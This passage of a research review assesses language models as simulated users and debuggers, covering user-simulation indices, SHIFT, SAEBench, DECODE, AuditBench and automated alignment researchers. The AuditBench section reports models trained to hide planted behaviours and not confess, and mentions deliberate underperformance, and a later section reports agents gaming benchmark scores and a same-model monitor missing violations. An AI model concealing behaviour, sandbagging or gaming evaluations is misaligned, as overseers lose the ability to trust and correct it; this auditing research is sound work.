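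In an experiment, a simulated user should sound human, act as people do, judge the system as they would, and lead researchers to the same conclusion about which method is best that real users would. It may do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Does it behave like people?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench to 451 people and 31 language models. The people and models played customers asking an agent to change a flight or return a purchase, and the agent was always GPT-5.2.

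Their User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour: the style of the messages, how much information they contain, how the customer handles uncertainty and questions, and how the customer reacts when something goes wrong. For each measure, such as the percentage of polite messages, they compare the model's value M with the human value H:

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

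GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so it scores about 48 on politeness. The fifth part of the index compares how often the agent succeeded with people and with the model on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that people and the model gave the agent.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. People reached 92.7, a figure that comes from comparing separate groups of participants with each other.

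| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Part of the gap comes from style, such as how often a message contains a dash or has three words or fewer, which would hardly matter in debugging. Without style, the gap shrinks from 16.7 points to 11.5.

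The models also gave more details at the start than people did and were less likely to accuse the agent of a mistake. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. Similarly, a simulated debugger that always gave complete and orderly feedback could make a debugging tool look better than it is.

Telling the model to act more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, up from 7%, while people did so in 6% of theirs. It also expressed emotion less often. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

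More capable models do not necessarily simulate users better. Outside the GPT family, general ability did not reliably predict a model's score, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than the newer GPT-5. The four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation all scored below 68.

The index has two weaknesses as a guide for debugging experiments. Its behavioural scores compare averages, so a model that objects as often as people do gets a perfect score even if it objects to different things. The human participants also dealt with only one agent, so the study cannot show whether simulated users would rank several agents correctly. Simulated customers who make the task too easy don't distort a ranking if they help every agent equally.

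### Does it judge like people?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations that people had rated. Its ratings of the agent's human-likeness were 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-option scale, more than half the scale's range. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

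Naous and colleagues used about 130,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT to try to train a simulated user that judges the assistant's answers as well as replying to them. Before writing each message, the model had to privately assess the assistant's last answer. The assessment had five parts: a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant had followed the instructions, whether the user would criticise or praise it, and a short reason.

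Real users had not written down such assessments, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations. It labelled 14% of turns as critical of the assistant, 1% as praise and the rest as neutral. The neutral turns include both satisfied users and those who rephrased a request without complaining. Similarly, when people correct an explanation but don't mention a feature, it is unclear whether they accept the model's use of it.

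The table compares prompted models with models trained to produce these assessments. The first pair of columns shows whether the model criticised the assistant at the same points as real users. The second pair shows the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings in a separate set of 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing.

| Gemma 3 model | Criticism, F1: prompted | Trained | Ratings, correlation: prompted | Trained |
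|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 57.3 | 69.3 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12B | 67.1 | 73.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27B | 72.4 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training improved the two smaller models on both measures. At 27B, the prompted model was better than the trained model at criticising at the right time. The trained model did better on ratings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look. Users criticised the assistant in 3,464 of the 9,484 test turns, so a model that always criticised would score 53.5, not far below the prompted 4B model. Gemini's score of 79.0, the highest in the study, may be inflated because Gemini also provided the labels and judged the replies. The ratings are better evidence because they came from people, but the highest correlation, 0.40, is too low for a simulated user's rating of a single conversation to replace a person's.

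### Does it make the same corrections?

Feedback on an agent's work is closer to debugging than customer service is. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns users' corrections of coding agents into rules for later tasks, such as a rule to clean up temporary files before finishing. They needed many corrections to test it, so they had GPT-6 Luna play users with fixed preferences. At each step, the model interpreted the interaction, identified the preferences that applied, decided whether to object, and checked for violations it had missed.

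To validate this procedure, they used interaction data from five AI researchers, separate from the user profiles in their main experiments. They picked 357 moments when a researcher corrected the agent and 433 comparable moments when the researcher did not.

| Measure | Average over the five researchers |
|---|---|
| Share of human corrections at which the simulated user also objected | 0.953 |
| Share of simulated objections that matched a human correction in time | 0.864 |
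| Share of other moments at which it stayed silent | 0.940 |
| Share of human corrections for which it identified the same preference | 0.668 |

The simulated user was good at recognizing when to object, with an F1 of 0.906, but worse at identifying the reason. It missed about 5% of the human corrections, and in more than a quarter of cases it objected at the right moment but did not give the researcher's reason. In a debugging experiment, such a user would notice that something was wrong with a prediction but often strike out the wrong word.

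The test also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in use, because 45% of the selected moments were corrections. Suppose people corrected only one answer in ten. In every 1,000 moments, a simulated user with the same error rates would object at 95 of the 100 where a person made a correction and at 54 of the 900 where a person did not. More than a third of its 149 objections would be false alarms.

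The 790 moments also come from only five people, all in the same profession, so they are weak evidence of how well the procedure imitates other users.

The memory system in *TellOnce* violated users' preferences least often in all six comparisons with other memory systems, but the study did not repeat these comparisons with people. GPT-6 Luna played the users, turned their corrections into rules, checked the agent's work against those rules and scored the result. If it misunderstood a kind of preference, it could make the same mistake in all four roles, and the scores would not reveal the error.

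### Strategies that carried over to people

A simulated user that imitates people imperfectly may still be good enough to train or choose a better method. Naous and colleagues trained a small assistant with simulated users, using the simulated users' ratings as the reward. Before this training, the assistant met 28.8% of the requirements on a set of checklists. It met 40.5% after training with a prompted 4B model as the user, and 41.4% with their trained 4B user model. The trained user model's ratings agreed much better with people's, but using it instead of the prompted model improved the assistant's score by less than one percentage point. Gemini marked the checklists, so the result still needs confirmation from human users.

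Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, did test their assistant with people. They trained Qwen3-8B to ask good questions before it writes a prompt for an image generator. The researchers started with a detailed description of a photograph, removed up to 15 details and gave the assistant the rest. A second language model played the user. It knew the full description but was to reveal only what the assistant asked about. The assistant's reward was the share of missing details in its final prompt:

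reward = missing details recovered / details removed.

When the simulated user answered one question for every missing detail, training raised the share recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study and analysed 456 rounds with 76 people. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Everyone had three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the original one. The trained assistant's questions improved the final prompt and the generated image more than the original's did, on all four measures of similarity to the photograph and its description. For example, the similarity between the prompt and the description rose by an average of 0.035 with the trained assistant and 0.018 with the original one.

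This is good evidence that a strategy learned with simulated users can work with people. But the simulation did not accurately model when people stop answering questions. Its impatient user had a randomly chosen limit that did not depend on question quality. Real participants answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the original. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough.

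The benefits were also smaller with people. The trained assistant's advantage in similarity was between 0.040 and 0.195 in the simulations, depending on the measure and conditions, but between 0.014 and 0.034 with people. Some of this difference must come from the task, since participants wrote their own requests, which were often detailed, and nobody removed anything from them.

Making the simulated user more lifelike did not help either. When tested with impatient simulated users, an assistant trained with the impatient user recovered 65.9% of the missing details, while one trained with the patient user recovered 69.1%.

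Transfer from simulated users to people is harder in debugging. The participants in the human study could see the photograph, so they knew the right answers almost as well as the simulated user did, but someone inspecting a classifier's explanation has no corrected classifier to consult. The study also compared only two versions of one assistant, so it confirmed a single ranking.

### A comparison in debugging

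The closest test of a language model as a debugger used image classifiers. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses concept bottleneck models, which score an image for a set of concepts and then predict the label from these scores. When the concepts have names, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "beach", the list serves as a global explanation.

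Six people selected the concepts that seemed to be shortcuts. For models with named concepts, a language model also made this selection, answering yes or no for each name. One dataset was Waterbirds, in which the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds but can rely on the background instead.

The researchers' repair method, CBDebug, removes the rejected concepts and then reduces the influence of training images that fit the shortcut. It trains a small model to distinguish the real combinations of concept scores and labels from combinations with shuffled labels. Each image gets the weight

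u = η / (1 − η),

where η is the estimated probability that its combination is a shuffled one. Suppose that η is 0.2 for a waterbird on a beach, a common combination in the training data, and 0.8 for a waterbird on grass. Their weights are then 0.25 and 4, so the second image counts 16 times as much in retraining. CBDebug also blends pictures of the rejected concepts into images with low weights.

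Enouen and Galhotra report results for several versions of the repair. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) for the model with named concepts. MetaShift is another image dataset with a known shortcut.

| Repair | Waterbirds: people | Waterbirds: language model | MetaShift: people | MetaShift: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.8 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Remove the concepts | 13.9 | 2.5 | 73.9 | 79.6 |
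| Remove and retrain | 33.2 | 38.0 | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| Blending only | 25.9 | 32.9 | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| Weighting only | 55.6 | 61.9 | 87.3 | 84.1 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 58.3 | 89.3 | 87.5 |

The five repairs form ten pairs on each dataset. On Waterbirds, the same repair does better in every pair whether the feedback comes from people or from the language model. On MetaShift this holds for nine pairs, and in the exception, blending and weighting, the two repairs differ by at most one point. On each dataset, a researcher who had used only the language model would have picked the same best repair as one who had used feedback from people.

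This is encouraging, but it is an easy test of a simulated user. All five repairs were given the same feedback, so their ranking depends mainly on how each one used it. Any feedback that identified the main background concepts might have produced a similar ranking. Comparing explanation methods would be a harder test, because the simulated user would have to benefit from each explanation as much as people do.

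With human feedback, CBDebug's accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16 points over the six sessions, so the 6-point lead with the language model's feedback doesn't show that its feedback was better than people's. Waterbirds has also been in use since 2019, so the language model may have read in its training data that the backgrounds are a shortcut, which would have helped it give feedback.

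The study then used the language model's feedback on two datasets for which it had no human sessions. On photographs of faces, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, it raised the AUROC, a measure on which guessing gives 50, from 39.3 to 58.0. These figures show that the model's feedback helped the repair, but its agreement with six people about birds is no evidence that it would agree with a dermatologist about skin lesions.

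### How to validate a simulated debugger

Researchers who want to replace the people giving feedback with a language model first need sessions with people on the same task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using separate human data to improve a simulated user and to evaluate it. For debugging, the evaluation sessions should involve different people and different bugs from those used to adjust the prompt. Published experiments could supply some of these sessions, but the language model may have been trained on their results.

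Researchers should then compare individual decisions. Suppose a person and a simulated user each inspect 200 words and reject 40, and 24 of the words are the same. They disagree on 16 words that only the person rejected and 16 that only the simulated user rejected, so they agree on 168, or 84%. A program that never rejected anything would agree with the person on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

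κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how many words each rejects. Here pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so κ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. For the program that rejects nothing, κ is 0. On the User-Sim Index's formula, the simulated user would score 100, because it rejected as many words as the person did.

A kappa of 0.5 between a simulated user and a person is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. If two people typically reach 0.5, the simulated user agrees with a person as well as another person would, but if they typically reach 0.8, it agrees less well. Researchers should also report kappa separately for obvious and subtle bugs, since good agreement on the obvious ones can hide poor agreement on the subtle ones.

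A simulated user that passes this test may still favour the wrong method. To check for this, researchers should have people and simulated users work with every explanation method being compared, with a random explanation, and with none. If the language model does equally well without an explanation, it is probably relying on prior knowledge of such bugs, and its results are weak evidence of which explanation would help people. Researchers could validate Guo and colleagues' test with toxic comments, which used Qwen3-14B in place of people, by giving people the same cases.

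People don't have to repeat the whole experiment. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. But if the set is too small, the human ranking becomes unreliable. Suppose people repair a bug 60% of the time with one method and 50% with another. With 20 people per method, the worse method would still score higher in about one experiment in five. Researchers can therefore check the simulated ranking only on pairs of methods whose results with people clearly differ.

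Researchers have to check simulated users against people again when the task changes, because a model that imitates crowdworkers reading film reviews may be a poor imitation of doctors reading medical records. They also have to repeat the check for a new version of the language model or a new prompt, even one written to make the model behave more like a person.

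## How is debugging tested on large language models, and what part do people still play?

In the newsgroups experiment, people struck out words that a classifier should not use. SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming, applies the same idea inside a language model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had a person read the sparse autoencoder latents that a classifier relied on and remove those unrelated to the task. Later benchmarks kept parts of this procedure, mostly without the person.

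### SHIFT: a person removes latents

The classifier had to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. This is the strongest form of filtered decoy, with a productivity and a coverage of 1. Such data doesn't show whether the classifier should learn profession or gender, so someone has to supply that information.

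The classifier worked on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activity vector x into

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε,

where vᵢ is the direction of latent i, fᵢ is how strongly it is active (zero for most latents), b is a fixed offset, and ε is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. This remainder made up 1% to 15% of the variance. A person reading the latents cannot see a shortcut that lies in the remainder.

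SHIFT has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the biased data.
2. Estimate how much its output would change if each latent were set to zero. Testing every latent separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues approximate the effects with gradients.
3. Have a person inspect the latents with the largest effects and decide which are irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of what the person would reject.
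4. Set the rejected latents to zero and, optionally, retrain the classifier.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on balanced test data. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, ideally 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
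| Program removes gender latents | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Program removes gender neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first row also tests whether the classifier learned the decoy. The classifier clearly did, since its predictions matched gender far more often than profession and were wrong in three out of four cases in the worst group.

With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. The program that removed gender latents matched the person's average accuracy but did 13 points worse on the worst group, even though it had access to gender labels, which the person does not need. The person's choices therefore seem to have been better, although the table doesn't show variation between runs or between judges.

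Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works even when nobody knows the unintended signal in advance. This experiment is a weak test of that claim, because they chose the signal themselves, and most people would suspect that a classifier of nurses and professors relies on gender. A stronger test would use judges who don't know which of several shortcuts the model has learned. The table also lacks a control in which a program removes the same number of latents at random.

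### Replacing the person with a program

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) adapted SHIFT to compare autoencoders. This required selecting latents many times, so they used two methods to replace the person who made the selections.

In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how closely each latent was related to each concept, from 0 to 4. It based each rating on the five texts that activated the latent most, out of 10,000 random web texts, and the five words that the latent promoted most. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt where its ratings differed from theirs. Afterwards, Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They apparently measured this on the same examples used to adjust the prompt, so agreement on new latents may be lower.

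In the second version, a program replaces the judge. In seconds, it trains another classifier to predict gender and removes the latents that contribute most to that classifier's predictions.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included an automatic version in a suite of eight measures, which they applied to more than 200 autoencoders. They call it Spurious Correlation Removal. The score, as defined in the 2024 study, is

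S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base).

All three terms are accuracies on the intended task, measured on balanced data. A_base is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_abl is its accuracy after the program removed ("ablated") the selected latents, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means no improvement, 1 means the repair raised accuracy to A_oracle, and a negative score means the repair lowered accuracy.

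In the SHIFT experiment, for example, A_base = 61.9, A_abl = 88.5 and A_oracle = 93.0, so the person's score is 26.6 / 31.1 = 0.86. The program that removed gender latents also scores 0.86, because its average accuracy was the same. With worst-group accuracy in the formula instead, the person scores 0.76 and the program 0.57. A benchmark that reports only the score based on average accuracy would not show this difference.

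The score also becomes unstable if the biased classifier is already nearly as good as the oracle. If their accuracies differ by 31 points, one point of accuracy changes the score by 0.03, but if they differ by 5 points, it changes the score by 0.2.

Automatic selection changes what the test measures, because it starts from labels for the shortcut and the bug is therefore known in advance. The score shows whether an autoencoder isolates a known concept in a few latents. This would help a human debugger, but the test does not show whether she would find those latents or recognise what they mean. Karvonen and colleagues report that scores with and without the language model's judgement correlate at r = 0.81. This supports dropping the language model from the procedure, but it is little evidence on whether a person can be dropped, since neither version included one.

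### The audit of the benchmark

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the measures in SAEBench, which he had helped build. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, did badly in all three parts of the audit.

In the first part, Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. When the program removed ten latents, the average score was 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008. He calculates that two autoencoders, each scored once, must differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be reliable, so scores of 0.17 and 0.20 would be too close. With 500 latents removed, the required difference rises to 0.086.

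The second part followed autoencoders through their training. A quality score should generally rise as training proceeds, but it fell when 500 latents were removed. With ten removed, it fell for two of the four autoencoders, so a researcher could conclude that further training had made them worse. Chanin also trained four similar variants three times each. With five or ten latents removed, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds.

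For the third part, he used artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how well each of 35 autoencoders had recovered them, and he added a perfect autoencoder for comparison. When the program removed ten latents, 11 of the 35 scored higher than the perfect one. The rank correlation between the score and true quality was 0.65 with ten latents removed, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500.

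One possible reason is that the test removes a fixed number of latents. In a perfect autoencoder, a single latent represents the spurious feature, so removing nine more can only do damage. A worse autoencoder may spread the feature over several latents, in which case removing ten would do less damage.

A related score, Targeted Probe Perturbation, checks whether removing the latents for one class harms that class's classifier more than the classifiers for other classes. It also fell during training, and at ten latents it had almost no correlation with true quality. Chanin advises against using either score. The most reliable measure in the audit uses simple classifiers trained on a few latents and covers 113 datasets, while the two failed scores use two datasets each.

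The audit's training results come from a single language model, and its artificial data may differ from real activity in ways that matter. When Chanin varied the artificial data, the correlation at the usual settings ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. But the fall during training occurred with a real language model, which is reason enough not to use this score to choose an autoencoder for human debugging. The audit does not undermine the SHIFT experiment itself, which measured the repaired classifier's accuracy directly.

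### Models that write and grade explanations

Someone who uses SHIFT on a larger model may face tens of thousands of latents. Researchers therefore have a language model write a short explanation of each latent, and have the same model or another one grade the explanation. In a typical test, the grader uses the explanation to try to distinguish texts that activate the latent from randomly chosen texts.

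An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose a latent responds to the word "she", but most of the sampled texts that activate it happen to be about nursing. The model explains it as "texts about nursing". The grader can easily tell nursing texts from random ones, so the explanation scores highly. A person repairing the classifier of nurses and professors would then judge the latent relevant and keep it, and the gender bias would remain.

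Asking more models may not help if they all make the same mistake, so the check has to be independent of any model's judgment. A person could read the texts before seeing the explanation, or researchers could measure whether the latent responds to "she" in a text about football.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that brings people back into this process. They applied it to 16,384 latents of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models had each explained every latent, and one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also graded two of the three tests. Three interpretability researchers used the tool to look for faults, such as explanations that miss a shared word pattern or latents that respond to texts with nothing in common.

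Some faults showed up only when an expert compared two latents. One latent responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", and another responded only to "state". Each explanation was correct, but the boundary between the latents was arbitrary. Removing only the first latent would leave part of the concept in place.

Each expert worked for about two hours and assigned 138 to 168 labels by hand. The tool then trained a classifier on these labels to label the remaining latents. In all three experts' results, about half of the latents fell into the "well explained" category, and most failures were attributed to latents without a coherent pattern. If that is right, rewriting the explanations would not fix most of the failures.

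To measure the quality of the labels, Kim and colleagues made a reference set of the 233 latents that at least one expert had assigned by hand to a final category. An author decided the reference labels after consulting the reasons given by Claude Opus 4.8. The baseline was a fixed rule that used only the automatic scores.

| Source of the labels | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Rule based on scores | 0.36 |
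| One expert and the trained classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert's labels by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Labels from the trained classifier | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The score of 0.62 for three experts mostly reflects wider coverage rather than teamwork. Every latent in the reference set had a hand label from at least one expert, so the score included none of the classifier's weaker labels. Wider coverage added 158 correct labels, while majority voting added a net 9. The reference set covers only 1.4% of the latents, and the score does not measure the quality of the classifier's labels for the other 16,151.

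Among the faults, people helped most with latents that lacked a coherent pattern. The experts' sessions identified 67% to 87% of these, while the rule identified only 10% and classed 58% as well explained. The rule did better on latents that really were well explained, identifying 84% of them compared with 55% to 75% in the experts' sessions.

The outside check was not fully independent either. One expert read the models' shared explanation before the texts and later had to reverse three labels, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring. Claude's reasons could have had a similar effect on the author who decided the reference labels. The experts also did not see a random sample, because the tool selected latents that would be useful for training its classifier. To estimate how many explanations in the whole set are wrong, people would have to check latents drawn at random. If they found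 60 errors among 200, the error rate in the full set would probably lie between 24% and 36%.

### AuditBench: finding a hidden behaviour

Other tests measure whether an investigator can find out what is wrong with a chat assistant. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, again by two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

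The investigator is a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent. It can always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model decides whether any of them is right. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool, so the success rate for one tool comes from 896 runs, though these cover only 14 behaviours.

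Three of the tools make the model produce text in unusual ways. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, the model continues a text outside the chat format. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes many different inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

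| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can bring up good evidence without helping the agent that uses it, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons. First, the agent may hardly use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Second, the tool may distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Third, the agent may fail to interpret the evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests,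 the autoencoder latents pointed to "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Latents helped in some cases. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. But the researchers had developed their tools on 12 models, including this one, and several other tools did better on it.

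Like SimEvals, a test of the tool alone shows only whether the evidence is there. But Sheshadri and colleagues found the gap for only one agent. A person who reads "competitive programming" might immediately think of cheating on tests, so the low success rates with latents do not show that latents are useless to people.

The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers planted the behaviour as on which tool it used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark with only the easiest type would have made several tools look useful even though they fail on other types.

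The success rate does not measure false alarms, because the agent can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty and every model in the suite has a planted behaviour. The agent also gets no credit for finding the base model's own quirks, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge exist.

### Did the models have the behaviours?

Before using AuditBench models to test a new auditing method, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked whether the models behaved as described. They screened 13 versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. They had registered two criteria in advance:

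- On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, the model had to show it in more than 50% of its responses.
- The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the original Qwen3-14B had to be above 20 percentage points.

Seven of the 13 met both. Among the six that failed were the models for flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalty to Russia.

The two criteria exclude different problems. A model that flatters users in 60% of its responses would meet the first criterion, but training has added little if the original model did so in 50%. If a model shows a behaviour in 30% of its responses and the original never does, the training has worked, but an auditor could easily try several prompts without seeing the behaviour.

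Sheshadri and colleagues had also tested their models and found that each Llama version showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, a weaker test than requiring a gap of more than 20 points. They also report that the Llama versions displayed flattery and self-promotion in ordinary responses, the behaviours for which the Qwen versions failed the screening. As with decoys, models can differ in whether they adopt a behaviour.

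The screening does not prove that the six behaviours are absent. Kane and colleagues used one set of trigger prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the responses, and a behaviour meant to be subtle may rarely reach a judge's threshold. They wanted clear test cases for their own method, so they didn't need to assess the whole benchmark. The result also doesn't apply directly to the main AuditBench scores, which come from Llama.

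An audit can fail because the model does not show the behaviour clearly. If auditors could find only behaviours that a model shows clearly, even a perfect auditor would succeed on 7 of these 13 models, or 54%. Researchers who report success rates should therefore give them separately for the models that pass a screening.

### People as auditors

People have also done this kind of audit. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, four teams investigated a model without knowing what the researchers had planted in it, and three discovered its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the reward signal. This shows that people can find such a fault, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The teams only had to identify the objective, so the result does not show whether they could have removed it. In another exercise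 that year, ordinary access to the models' outputs was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

Such exercises are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot investigate the same model afresh. An agent can start afresh every time. AuditBench needed 13 × 56 × 16 = 11,648 investigations. If each person could investigate each of the 14 behaviours only once, the same number would take 832 people.

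The practical case for agents is therefore strong, but AuditBench does not compare them with people. Researchers could check the agent's ranking of the tools by having a few dozen people investigate some of the models with the tools it ranked best and worst.

### Automated researchers and 28 human ones

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents can repair language models. It covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and invented claims, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents run by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a single graphics processor for about 30 minutes and saw the resulting scores. The agents did this debugging without people and largely without explanations. They worked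 from benchmark scores and published research, and nobody inspected an explanation of the faulty model.

For each benchmark, the score is

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers. This has the same form as the score for Spurious Correlation Removal. A method's overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if the method fails to improve one of them. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third scores 0, while one that closes 20% on all three scores 0.2. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

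The leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures on a held-out benchmark. The agents never saw this benchmark, so the improvement is good evidence of repair. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. The study team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

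Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result is also the highest of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If all methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would appear about 8 points better than it really was. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would appear about 3 points better.

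Scoring by geometric mean makes having only one attempt a bigger disadvantage, because a zero on any benchmark makes the whole score zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. Some of these ideas may have worked on all benchmarks but one, and a researcher who saw the scores might have fixed that in the next version. A fairer test would either let people see their results and revise or give the agents only one attempt, and would then compare the best human idea with the best agent idea on new benchmarks.

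Starting from the human ideas in another 30 runs did not improve the agents' results. But the agents could abandon an idea after trying it, and they had read the same research as in the runs without human ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that people should choose the failures and build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

The researchers also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others used training data that imitated the benchmark. Another instance of Claude Opus 4.8 had to approve each method's code before it ran. An agent and a monitor based on the same model may overlook the same violations, so the held-out benchmark, which the agents could not access, is the more important safeguard.

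### Imitating a debugger and doing without one

A language model can replace a person in debugging in two senses. It may imitate a human debugger, so that researchers can use it to predict how well people would do with a tool, or it may repair bugs well on its own. A model could do either without the other. For example, a model that finds faults people overlook would debug well but imitate people poorly, while one that misses the same faults as people would be much more useful for testing interfaces than for repairing bugs.

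To support the first claim, researchers have to compare the model's decisions with people's on the same cases, as they would for any other simulated user. Measuring the repaired model's accuracy is not enough, because two debuggers can make different choices and reach the same accuracy, as the person and the program did in the SHIFT experiment.

To support the second claim, researchers have to show that the repaired model does better on tests the debugging model has not seen and that the original fault is gone, and check that nothing else has broken. The debugging model doesn't have to resemble people. To claim that it repairs bugs better than people do, researchers also have to give both sides the same time, feedback and number of attempts.

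| Study | Same cases for people and models | Test of a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Yes, 60 examples used to adjust the judge | Yes |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | No | No |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Same benchmarks, but only the agents could revise | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, but the comparison was a fixed rule based on models' scores | No |

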